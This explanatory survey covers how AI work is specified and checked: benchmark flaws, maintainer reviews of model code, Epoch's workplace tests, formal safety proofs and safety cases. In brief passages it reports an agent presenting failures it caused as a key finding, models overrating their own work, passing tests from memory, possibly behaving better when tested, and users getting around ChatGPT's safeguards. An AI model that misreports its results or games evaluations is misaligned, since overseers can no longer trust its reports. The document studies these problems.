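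People can overlook errors, so researchers also use fuzzing, running software on large numbers of random inputs. Wesselink and colleagues run a version of each program this way and check whether its outputs satisfy the specification. If a correct program fails, the specification is wrong or too strict. The test misses specifications that are too weak, because a correct program always passes them. To catch these, the tester also has to try wrong answers, such as 15 for the list 3, 7, 5, and see whether the specification rejects them.

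Formal proof can also help find mistakes in specifications. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that no program could meet a given specification, or that the supplied example program violated it. This revealed several errors that human reviewers had missed. However, this method doesn't find specifications that are too weak, and neither does fuzzing a correct program.

Another method is to compare a specification with other descriptions of the same behaviour. Donaldson's group used it on SPIR-V, a language for programming graphics processors, whose official rules were complex and ambiguous. They wrote a formal version of the rules and compared it with the official text, several collections of tests, an existing checking program and the judgement of engineers. Every disagreement exposed an error in at least one of them. The work led to simpler rules, which are now part of the official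 specification.

In that project and a similar one, an automatic tool compared the descriptions on every example up to a modest size. This method relies on most errors showing up in small examples. After the group fixed the errors, larger examples revealed no more, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that none remain.

Some software is easier to specify than its complexity suggests. Donaldson and colleagues have begun a project called Keystone to verify the software that runs language models. A model computes its next word, or part of a word, as an exact mathematical function of its weights and the preceding text. The specification can therefore require a fast, complicated program to compute the same function. A proof would show that the software runs the model correctly, but the model's answers could still be wrong.

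## Judging work that has no exact specification

Most work has no specification exact enough for a formal proof. A client accepts a logo, or a manager accepts a report, because it looks good enough to use. Benchmark designers want to score thousands of answers cheaply, so they usually write automatic tests instead of relying on this kind of judgment. A system can pass those tests and still produce work that nobody would accept.

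### What an automatic grader leaves out

Much of the evidence on this gap comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how it works. Each task begins with an issue, a bug report or request that the project's developers have since dealt with. The model receives the issue and the old code, and writes a change. The grader then runs two sets of tests that the model never sees. One set fails on the old code and should pass if the change resolves the issue. The other already passes and should still pass after the change.

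Suppose an issue reports that a program misreads dates before 1970. A model copies the 40-line function that reads dates, corrects one line and uses the new version for old dates. All the tests pass, but a maintainer, who decides what goes into the project, might still refuse the change. It fits badly with the rest of the project, because anyone who later changes how the program reads dates will have to remember both copies. It may have side effects that no test covers, such as slowing down a feature that reads millions of dates. The code is also unclear, because a reader can't easily see how the two functions differ. Finally, the change may solve the wrong problem, because if the dates came from a damaged file, the program should have reported the damage.

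An answer to the wrong question is easy to miss, because every statement in it can be true. In an example from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of professional tax work, Anna moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asks whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. US sellers can exclude up to $250,000 of gains if they lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. An AI agent correctly replied that Anna would meet this condition on either date, but didn't mention that she would stop meeting it around the end of August 2027, which could cost her a lot of money if the sale ran late. A grader with "either date" in its answer key would mark the reply correct.

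### What maintainers thought of changes that passed

In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured the gap between code passing tests and maintainers accepting it. It recruited four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (late 2025). Of the 296 changes, 265 had passed the automatic tests. METR included the 31 that had failed to see whether the tests reject good work.

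The maintainers reviewed the changes in GitHub, as they normally do, and either accepted each one or requested improvements and gave a reason. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written it. METR asked them to apply their usual standards but overlook missing tests, an exception that favoured the models. They also worked without the automatic checks that normally run on a new change.

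For comparison, the maintainers reviewed 47 changes by human developers that the projects had accepted years earlier, and accepted only about 68% of them. On average, they judged these changes to be about 90% of the way to acceptable, so much of the disagreement was probably about finishing touches.

METR treated 68% as the best achievable acceptance rate and divided every acceptance rate by it. On average, acceptance was 24.2 percentage points below the automatic score with this adjustment and 34.9 points below without it. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and wrote a change that maintainers would accept on about 23%, or 34% after adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed.

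The size of the adjusted gap is less certain than it looks. The baseline rate comes from 47 changes, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which METR's error estimates leave out. The gap would still be about 16 points if the true baseline were 55%, and about 30 if it were 81%. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. That seems fair, since among the 31 failures it found a valid change for only one of 27 tasks.

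Maintainers rejected some changes for poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Other changes broke something elsewhere in the project, and some passed the tests without resolving the issue. The mix of problems varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing changes to be functionally wrong. With Claude Opus 4, many of the failures shifted from failed tests to poor code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

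METR notes that each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can usually revise a change after a review. The study therefore doesn't show that the models couldn't write acceptable code, and METR expects better prompting to fix many of the problems. Reviewers may also have recognised some of the human changes. The tasks were small, with human solutions averaging about 17 lines, and newer models might do better.

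The evidence on the trend is weak. Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 5.5 points. Among models that led the field at release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, acceptance rose faster than the automatic score.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

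METR's maintainers rejected changes that had passed the tests. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported that the tests also reject correct work. It audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six software engineers reviewing each one. They found that 59.4% of the tasks had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for the best programmer.

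About a third of the audited tasks had tests that required details the issue didn't mention. In one, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", so a correct change that uses any other name fails. Another 18.8% had tests for features that the issue didn't describe. One of those tasks came from a change that fixed three bugs, and its tests cover all three although the issue describes only one.

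OpenAI audited tasks that a model had struggled with, so 59.4% is not the rate of faulty tasks across the whole benchmark. The audit still found 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the 500, when the best score was 80.9%. This is compatible with METR's finding that the tests rarely rejected a valid change, because a model's change can be bad even when the task's test is unfair.

OpenAI's other reason was prior exposure to the tasks. Every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the issue, for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a setting called "edit_only", which the issue doesn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning described the setting as added in a particular version of the software. A model can pass an unfair test like this from memory, and such a pass is almost no evidence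 of programming skill.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the successor's tasks are broken. Some tasks have unfair tests, and others have tests that check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. The best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

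FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, uses a different standard. It grades a change on whether a project's maintainer would merge it, meaning accept it into the project. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, the model scored 49.1%, the best in the company's comparison, so about half of its changes still fell short of the standard. The tasks and models differ from METR's, so the two results don't show a trend.

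### Testing models on Epoch's own work

Programming is a favourable case because tests can check at least part of the result. The research group Epoch AI has tried models on a wider range of work that its own employees do. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October test, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

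Epoch graded the results with rubrics listing what it would expect from an employee's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work, and that the models may have met mainly the easier requirements, so the score doesn't mean that either model is two thirds as useful as an employee.

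Missed requirements compound like errors in a long solution. If a task has ten independent requirements and a model meets each one 65% of the time, it meets all ten about 1% of the time. At 82% per requirement, it meets all ten 14% of the time. Real requirements are not independent, so these figures are only a rough guide.

Some of the failures were failures of judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models can do. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style, but its chart contained far too much information, whereas an Epoch designer's was simple.

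*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second test, in November, in which none of six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, but on Epoch's own work Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable.

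No model met the standard on any task, partly because of how Epoch chooses the tasks. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could already do it acceptably most of the time. Removing tasks once models master them will always make models look unready.

The 17-point difference is harder to explain away, and it shows how much a combined index can hide. Lee breaks down the index for an earlier pair of models in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall and set a record in mathematics, but was three points behind in software engineering. Two models can have the same total but different strengths, and an employer may need only some of those strengths.

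Epoch's ranking also doesn't show which model is better at work in general. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, though they found it weak at software engineering.

### When a model prefers its own work

In Hong's November test, models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This matters most when an agent works alone and has to decide when a draft is finished, because an agent that overrates its draft will stop too early. Hong also found that models relied on their first attempts in research tasks, which fits this explanation but could have other causes.

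Lu and colleagues had already shown that models tend to accept their own wrong answers to questions with answer keys, where the mistakes can be counted. A chart or a research plan has no answer key, so the only evidence that a model has chosen badly is that people disagree with it. If Epoch had let the models grade the work, it might have concluded that they were ready to replace its staff.

People can be biased towards their colleagues' work too. METR's blind reviews offer some protection against this, but hiding the author is harder when only one of two charts follows the house style.

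### Success rates inside OpenAI

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents completed research tasks without human help between August and mid-October. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

A task that is easy to test is evidently not always easy for an agent, so how well defined the tasks are does not fully explain such differences. Mantell and Stewart found that the leading models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis. But code for running models had the lower success rate of the two, even though it is fairly easy to test because it either produces the right output quickly enough or doesn't. The lower rate may be because such code has to fit into a large existing system, which is also where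 many of the changes in METR's study fell short.

When success varies this much, the average depends heavily on the mix of tasks, as it did with OpenAI's open mathematics problems. OpenAI warns that its trend figures for research tasks could be affected in a similar way, because researchers may have changed what they delegate.

Tasks counted as successful can also involve a lot of human help. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. That same month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. People still decide which results are worth pursuing, which is the part of the job that has no exact specification.

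### Whether newer models are closing the gap

The longest-running measure of acceptance outside programming is the Remote Labor Index, a collection of 240 freelance projects in areas such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each AI result with a paid professional's work, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The best score rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in eight months, though The Decoder gives the later figure as 16.1%. The newer models also ran in better agent software, so the models account for only part of the increase.

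| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index, best agent | 2.5% at release | 15.8% eight months later |
| OpenAI's agents, tasks of two to four human hours | 23% in March 2026 | 46% in October 2026 |
| OpenAI's agents, tasks of four to eight human hours | 13% in March 2026 | 35% in October 2026 |
| Epoch's work tasks, Claude Fable | 65% in October 2026 (Fable 5.1) | 82% in November 2026 (Fable 5.2) |
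| Epoch's work tasks, GPT Astra | 65% in October 2026 (GPT-6) | 65% in November 2026 (GPT-6.2) |

Models are producing more acceptable work than they did a year ago. But the gap between acceptance and benchmark scores closes only if acceptance rises faster, and the two don't always rise together. Claude Fable's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 166 in October to 174 in November, a record according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Its score on Epoch's work rose too. GPT Astra gained about five points on the index over the same period, but its score on the work didn't change. Epoch may have changed some tasks between the two rounds, so these comparisons are approximate.

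The gap can also close merely because models get nearly everything right on the benchmark. Its score then has almost no room to rise, so any improvement in acceptance brings the two numbers closer. By that point the benchmark has stopped measuring progress, as happened with SWE-bench Verified.

Human grading doesn't remove the problem either. In OpenAI's GDPval, trained reviewers grade work on realistic tasks from many occupations. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.2 reached parity with human experts on it, while the effect of AI on the economy remained small. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) examined GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third such benchmark. They expect progress on all three to go along with practical usefulness. But the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, whereas working out what needs doing is a large part of many jobs,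 so even a high score wouldn't mean that a system could do a whole job.

### Whether a rubric turns judgement back into a benchmark

A rubric is a partial specification. It replaces the question "is this good enough?" with smaller questions that graders are more likely to agree on, and makes it possible to compare models. The task becomes much more like a benchmark for the grader, but it is still open-ended for a model that can't see the rubric.

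For Anna's tax question, a rubric that requires the answer to mention August 2027 would catch the agent's omission, but whoever wrote that requirement must already have known about the deadline. When the next client brings a different problem, nobody has written a rubric for it, and the accountant who reviews the agent's answer has to notice what is missing. A rubric can therefore measure how often a model's open-ended work is good, but it helps little in checking a new piece of work.

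Scoring work by how many requirements it meets can also hide a fatal mistake. A report on GPT-6 Astra's faulty experiment could be clear, well organised and complete, and so meet most items on a typical rubric, even though its main finding was wrong. A reader who believed that finding would be worse off than one who had never seen the report. Epoch deals with this by treating anything below 100% as unfinished. Training a model to raise its average rubric score offers less protection, because several minor improvements can raise the score more than fixing one serious error.

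Asking people for an overall verdict, as METR did, lets them raise objections that nobody anticipated. But such verdicts are inconsistent, and METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes. Adding reviewers can reduce this kind of random disagreement, but it can't make up for an item missing from a rubric, because all the graders work from the same list.

How much a mistake matters depends partly on how quickly someone can spot it. Epoch now partly automates its basic charts, even though Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable one only most of the time. That success rate is probably good enough for charts, because an employee can check one in a few seconds and ask for another. The same rate might save no time on a research report that takes a day to check.

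## Proving that an AI system is safe

An AI system that drives a vehicle or runs its own code can do damage before anyone reviews its work. Some researchers therefore want such systems to come with a proof of safety. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose an approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification.

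Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't give the same assurance as proof, because testers can miss serious failures. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day. They also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The bridge example supports good theory more than proof, since bridge engineers mostly rely on calculations with generous safety margins.

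Suppose a warehouse cart drives itself at up to 2.1 metres per second. In the world model, its brakes respond within 0.1 seconds and then slow it by at least 2 metres per second every second, and people walk at up to 1.5 metres per second. Under the specification, the cart must never be moving when it touches a person. The specification can't forbid all contact, because somebody could walk into a parked cart.

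The verifier calculates that the cart stops within 1.15 seconds, and that in this time the cart travels at most 1.31 metres and a person walks at most 1.73 metres. The cart therefore meets the specification if it brakes whenever a person comes within 3.1 metres.

Faster theorem proving would mainly help the verifier. In this example, verification takes a few lines of arithmetic, but for a large fleet of carts the proof could be far too long for people to write by hand. AI systems that write proofs with millions of lines might make such verification feasible. But theorem provers cannot be used to measure how well the brakes work, or to settle whether stopping before contact is safe enough.

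### Whether the world model can be right

The most common objection is that the guarantee covers the model and not the world. If somebody spills oil and the brakes work only half as well, the cart needs 5.7 metres instead of 3.1, so it may hit someone even though the proof is still valid. The essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes a critic's example in which engineers had a guarantee that the Perseverance Mars lander's software would run as designed, but no proof that the lander would land safely.

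Critics also object that a proof about the physical world would need detailed measurements of initial conditions. The essay replies that a model can work with ranges. For example, the proof can use an upper limit of 2.1 metres per second for the cart's speed instead of an exact measurement. It also covers every path a person could take at walking pace, so the model doesn't have to predict where people will go. Such a model is a sound over-approximation, meaning it allows everything that could happen and possibly some things that couldn't.

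That answers the objection about measurement, but over-approximation can make a system impractical. If the model allows for people running at 5 metres per second, the cart has to brake whenever anyone is within about 7.1 metres, and in a busy warehouse it would hardly move. For some systems, nobody knows how to choose a range. A proof about a persuasive chatbot would probably need a limit on what a conversation can lead a person to do, which is much harder to set than a limit on how fast a person can walk. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology.

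Biology is also difficult. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that one proposal would need about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately simplified cell, and predicting what a new virus would do to a human body is far harder.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI system has to predict the world well to carry out a dangerous plan, so if such systems are possible, sufficiently accurate world models should be too. This is only partly convincing, because a plan can succeed if the AI predicts one route well, whereas a safety proof has to cover every route. People might also be unable to inspect the AI's own model.

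Their other reply is stronger. Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Engineers can then watch for signs that an assumption has failed. A monitor could detect that the cart slowed down less than expected at its last stop and limit its speed to a crawl. This works only if there is a sign of trouble before the accident.

The system can also have a simple backup controller. The verifier then only needs to prove that the backup could still bring the system to safety after the next step or two, rather than that the complicated main controller is always safe. For the cart, the backup would apply the brakes.

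### Writing down what counts as harm

The cart's specification is short because the only harm it covers is a collision. Specifying that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder, because whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and what happens next. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice it believes is harmful. That would depend on reliably reading a neural network's beliefs, which is difficult.

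Developers could measure something easier than harm, such as complaints from users. But a system that strongly optimises for few complaints might learn to discourage people from complaining. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The better a system is at finding unusual ways to meet its specification, the more accurate the specification has to be.

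Young uses information theory in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* to argue that any specification of an external and ambiguous concept such as harm must be incomplete. That is plausible for harm in general, but it doesn't rule out exact specifications of narrower properties. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesis machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. A machine could check each order against a list of known pathogens, and a proof could show that it never makes anything on the list, but the proof wouldn't rule out its making something dangerous that isn't listed.

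It can also be easier to specify the behaviour of a whole system than that of its parts. For example, we can require that a car not hit pedestrians, even though nobody can say exactly which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. A proof of this requirement then has to cover the times when the car's vision system fails to recognise somebody.

AI systems could help people write specifications by finding situations in which two proposed versions disagree. A theorem prover could also reveal what a specification allows, for instance by quickly proving that a cart that never leaves its charger meets the safety specification. Someone still has to decide which behaviour is acceptable, and a valid proof can't correct a bad decision, just as it can't correct a mismatched formal statement.

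### What a verifier can prove about a neural network

Suppose a tiny neural network sets the cart's speed. Its only input is the distance *d* to the nearest person, between 0 and 10 metres. It has two neurons, simple units that each do a small calculation:

- Neuron *A* outputs *d* − 4 if that is positive, and otherwise 0.
- Neuron *B* outputs *d* − 6 if that is positive, and otherwise 0.

The speed in metres per second is *A* − *B*. The verifier has to prove that the speed does not exceed 2.1 at any distance in the range.

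The method that needs the least computation bounds each neuron separately. *A* is between 0 and 6 and *B* is between 0 and 4, so *A* − *B* is at most 6. This bound is correct but useless, because it allows for *A* being at its largest while *B* is at its smallest. Both depend on the same distance, so that can't happen.

A better method bounds each neuron with a straight line. Over this range, *A* is never more than 0.6*d*, and *B* is never less than 0.6*d* − 3.6. Subtracting the bound on *B* from the bound on *A* shows that the speed is at most 3.6, which is closer but still not enough.

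The verifier can then split the range at 6 metres. Up to 6 metres, *B* is 0 and *A* is at most 2, so the speed is at most 2. Above 6 metres, the speed is (*d* − 4) − (*d* − 6), which is always 2. This proves the limit for every distance from 0 to 10 metres.

Many modern verifiers combine these methods. They first compute rough bounds, which takes little more work than running the network, then split the problem where the bounds are too loose. The bounds tend to get looser as layers are added. Splitting tightens them, but each extra neuron that can be on or off can double the number of cases, as an extra variable can in a logic formula.

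In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced a verifier called Reluplex and used it to prove properties of neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 neurons. They also proved that verifying such networks is NP-complete in general, so unless P equals NP, no method is fast for every network.

The annual competition VNN-COMP compares verifiers on networks of many sizes. Its 2022 edition included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. Kimi K2, an open-weight language model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many.

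The kind of property matters even more than the size of the model. For an image classifier, people typically want to know whether small changes to one picture can change its label. The verifier can express "small changes" as a range for each pixel, just as it used a range of distances for the cart. A proof that they can't change the label covers only images close to that picture. For a language model, people want to know whether any conversation can lead to a dangerous answer. Nobody can write either the conversations or the dangerous answers as a simple range of numbers, so even a verifier that could handle a trillion parameters would still need an exact property to prove.

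Dalrymple and colleagues describe proposals to replace neural networks in important places with ordinary programs that are easier to verify. An AI system could write these programs, or researchers could try to extract them from trained networks. A three-line program could easily replace the cart's network, but there is no comparable replacement for a large language model.

### Proving a limit on the probability of failure

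For Dalrymple and colleagues, a guarantee can also be a proven upper limit on the probability that the system breaks its specification. Suppose the cart has two brakes, each of which fails once in 10,000 stops. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million stops.

The calculation depends heavily on the brakes failing independently. If one stop in 100,000 happens on a patch of oil that makes both brakes fail, the real failure rate is about a thousand times higher than the calculated one. The same problem affects plans to have several AI models screen dangerous requests, because similar models tend to make the same mistakes.

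The limit can also allow for errors in the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, and the verifier proves that the system is safe for *n* steps if the model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that the system is then safe with probability at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. If *ε* is one in a million, this minimum is 99.9% over 1,000 steps but 37% over a million. A theorem prover can't supply the value of *ε*, so somebody still has to justify it.

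Testing can support a probability too, but it needs many trials. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a safety driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. This is a little generous, because a car with exactly that failure rate would complete a million miles without a failure 37% of the time. It takes about three million failure-free miles to be 95% confident that the rate is below one per million miles, and about three billion to be equally confident that it is below one per billion.

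Test results are also evidence about later use only if conditions stay similar. For example, human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them. An AI system might also recognise that someone is testing it and behave better than usual. A proof that covers every input would still hold in that case, which is an advantage over testing.

Some methods guarantee only that an estimate of the risk will approach the right value if the computer runs for long enough. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges that the estimate may be wrong at any particular moment, because the program may not yet have come across some kinds of failure. Users need to know how far off the estimate could still be, which the guarantee doesn't specify.

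### What the impossibility results rule out

Several recent papers argue that safety proofs face limits that no amount of computing power can remove, but the theorems in them are narrower than the titles suggest.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers a record *x* of a system's input, its output and the policy it should follow. The Kolmogorov complexity of *x* is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan's theorem applies to any formal system that never proves a false statement, can express claims about both policy compliance and complexity, and has proofs that a program can list. For large enough *n*, such a system can't prove any statement of the form "*x* complies with the policy, and its complexity is greater than *n*".

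Suppose the system proved, for a very large *n*, that some *x* has no program shorter than *n* bits. A program could go through all the proofs in order, stop at the first proof of such a statement and print its *x*. That program only has to contain the search procedure and the number *n*, so it is much shorter than *n* bits. So *x* has a program shorter than *n* bits, which contradicts the proved statement.

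Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant records above a certain complexity. This doesn't follow, because the theorem Hasan relies on rules out proving that a record is complex, not that it complies. Suppose the policy is that a cart's speed never exceeds 2 metres per second. A record might include millions of digits of random sensor noise, which would make it very complex, but a verifier would only need to check the speed. If Hasan's conclusion were right, the recommended remedy of attaching a separate proof to each record would also fail, because a formal system would still have to accept each proof.

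In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) proves a limit on what a verifier can approve. An AI assistant writes programs, and the verifier reads each one and decides whether it may run. The programs can do any computation, with no limit on time or memory. The verifier's rules are finite, and every verdict needs finite evidence that a machine can check. The table shows whether such rules can eventually confirm every program of each kind without error.

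| Requirement | Every program that breaks it | Every program that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these, within a fixed time limit | Yes | Yes, but possibly only by running the program for about the whole time |

Proving that a program will never perform a forbidden operation can be as hard as solving an open problem in mathematics. For example, a program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and perform the forbidden operation if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. This program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. Running it could reveal a violation, but no finite run can show that there will never be one.

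A gatekeeper that solved Goldbach's conjecture would still fail to approve some other safe programs. Pérez-Acle constructs one that searches for evidence of its own safety that the gatekeeper's rules would accept, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds any. If the rules never approve an unsafe program, the search never succeeds, so the program is safe but the rules can't approve it. The program is only slightly longer than the gatekeeper's checking procedure.

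In *The Alignment Trap*, Jasper Yao (2025) argues that checking an AI system's safety on every possible input is coNP-complete, even if some error is allowed. The argument resembles Katz and colleagues' result and assumes systems flexible enough to represent almost any behaviour. Yao also calls safety-critical AI a logical impossibility, but worst-case difficulty doesn't show that, since verifiers have proved useful properties of particular networks.

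None of these results rules out a gatekeeper that rejects some safe programs. The simplest one rejects any program that contains the forbidden operation anywhere. This rule is easy to check and never lets a violation through, but it also rejects many harmless programs. A gatekeeper is useful only if it can approve the programs people need.

Developers can improve the odds by building systems that are easy to verify. A programmer or AI assistant seeking approval can avoid unlimited searches and write the proof along with the code, so that the gatekeeper only has to check the proof. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the obstacle came from programs built to defeat the gatekeeper and rarely from typical ones. Random programs seldom do anything useful, so the simulations are weak evidence of how many useful programs a gatekeeper would have to reject.

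### ARIA's change of direction

The largest test of these ideas was going to be Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its first director was David Dalrymple, lead author of the 2024 proposal. Ammann writes in the updated programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a gatekeeper.

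In November 2025, ARIA dropped a plan to give £18 million to a single organisation for the machine learning part. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI had advanced faster than expected, and that commercial models would probably soon have many of the abilities the money was meant to develop. ARIA later cancelled the next round of projects on physical systems such as energy networks, but let existing projects finish. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says that events had disproved the assumption that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. A gatekeeper offers little protection against people who can run the same AI without one.

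Nora Ammann has since become director, and Dalrymple is now a technical adviser. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA is now seeking proposals from teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs of its most important properties. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group attacks what they build. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

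The emphasis has therefore moved from proving that AI systems are safe to using AI systems to prove that other software is secure. This is a more achievable goal. In an earlier US programme, verified software components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Hatfield-Dodds, who is sceptical of the wider proposal, broadly supports using AI to write verified software but says this can't replace work on AI safety.

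ARIA says it still believes in the original vision, and its reasons for changing direction have more to do with the speed of AI progress than with any failed attempt to build a gatekeeper. The change leaves the more ambitious idea largely untested.

Even a successful proof would have to convince people who had no part in producing it. Ammann notes that a regulator or customer needs good reason to believe that the proof concerns the system in front of them. If a developer proves something about a model and then retrains it, the proof covers only the old version, which is no longer in use.

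## Reviewing written safety cases

A developer that can't prove a system safe can still write a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Makers of aircraft, cars and medical devices have used safety cases for decades, and AI developers have begun to write them about their most capable models. Checking one is an open-ended and often long task. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues note in *LLMs as Judges* (2025) that the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents.

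### Claims, inferences and evidence

Engineers usually draw a safety case as a tree. The claim at the top is that the system is safe enough. The narrower claims below it are together supposed to establish it, and each of those rests on further claims or on evidence, such as test results. Each step up the tree is an inference.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the most widely used way of drawing the tree, shows claims as rectangles and evidence as circles. A parallelogram between a claim and the claims below it contains the strategy, which explains how the lower claims support the upper one. A hollow diamond marks a claim that the author hasn't finished supporting. Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) is a similar notation in which each argument should come with a side-warrant, a statement of why the step is justified. A side-warrant might state, for example, that a list of hazards is complete.

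Reviewers look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim or an inference. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone whose safety case claims that it can fly safely in the current wind. A possible defeater is unexpected turbulence higher up, which would make the claim false. Other defeaters weaken the support for a claim without showing that it is false. If the only wind reading came from the ground, the drone may still be safe, but the reading isn't enough to show that it is.

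### Three checks on a small case

Suppose the maker of the self-driving warehouse cart writes this safety case:

- **Top claim:** The cart is never moving when it touches a person.
- **Claim A:** The cart brakes whenever a person is within 3.1 metres.
- **Claim B:** A cart that brakes at that distance stops before it touches anyone.
- **Evidence for A:** In 2,000 trials, the cart braked every time somebody came that close.
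- **Evidence for B:** In 500 test stops, the cart slowed by at least 2 metres per second every second, which is enough according to the maker's calculation.

The tree is well formed because every claim has support and no claim supports itself. The top claim also follows from claims A and B. But the maker ran all 500 test stops with an empty cart. If a full load halves the braking, the cart needs 5.7 metres to stop safely, so it could hit someone even though the tree has no structural errors.

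| Check | Result for the cart | Whether a logic program could do it |
|---|---|---|
| The tree is well formed | Pass | Yes |
| Each conclusion follows | Pass | Yes, once somebody has translated the claims into logic |
| The evidence is true and sufficient | Fail | No, although it could compare recorded facts |

A program could have caught the mistake if the maker had recorded the load in each test and the loads the claim covers, but the maker would first have had to notice that load might matter.

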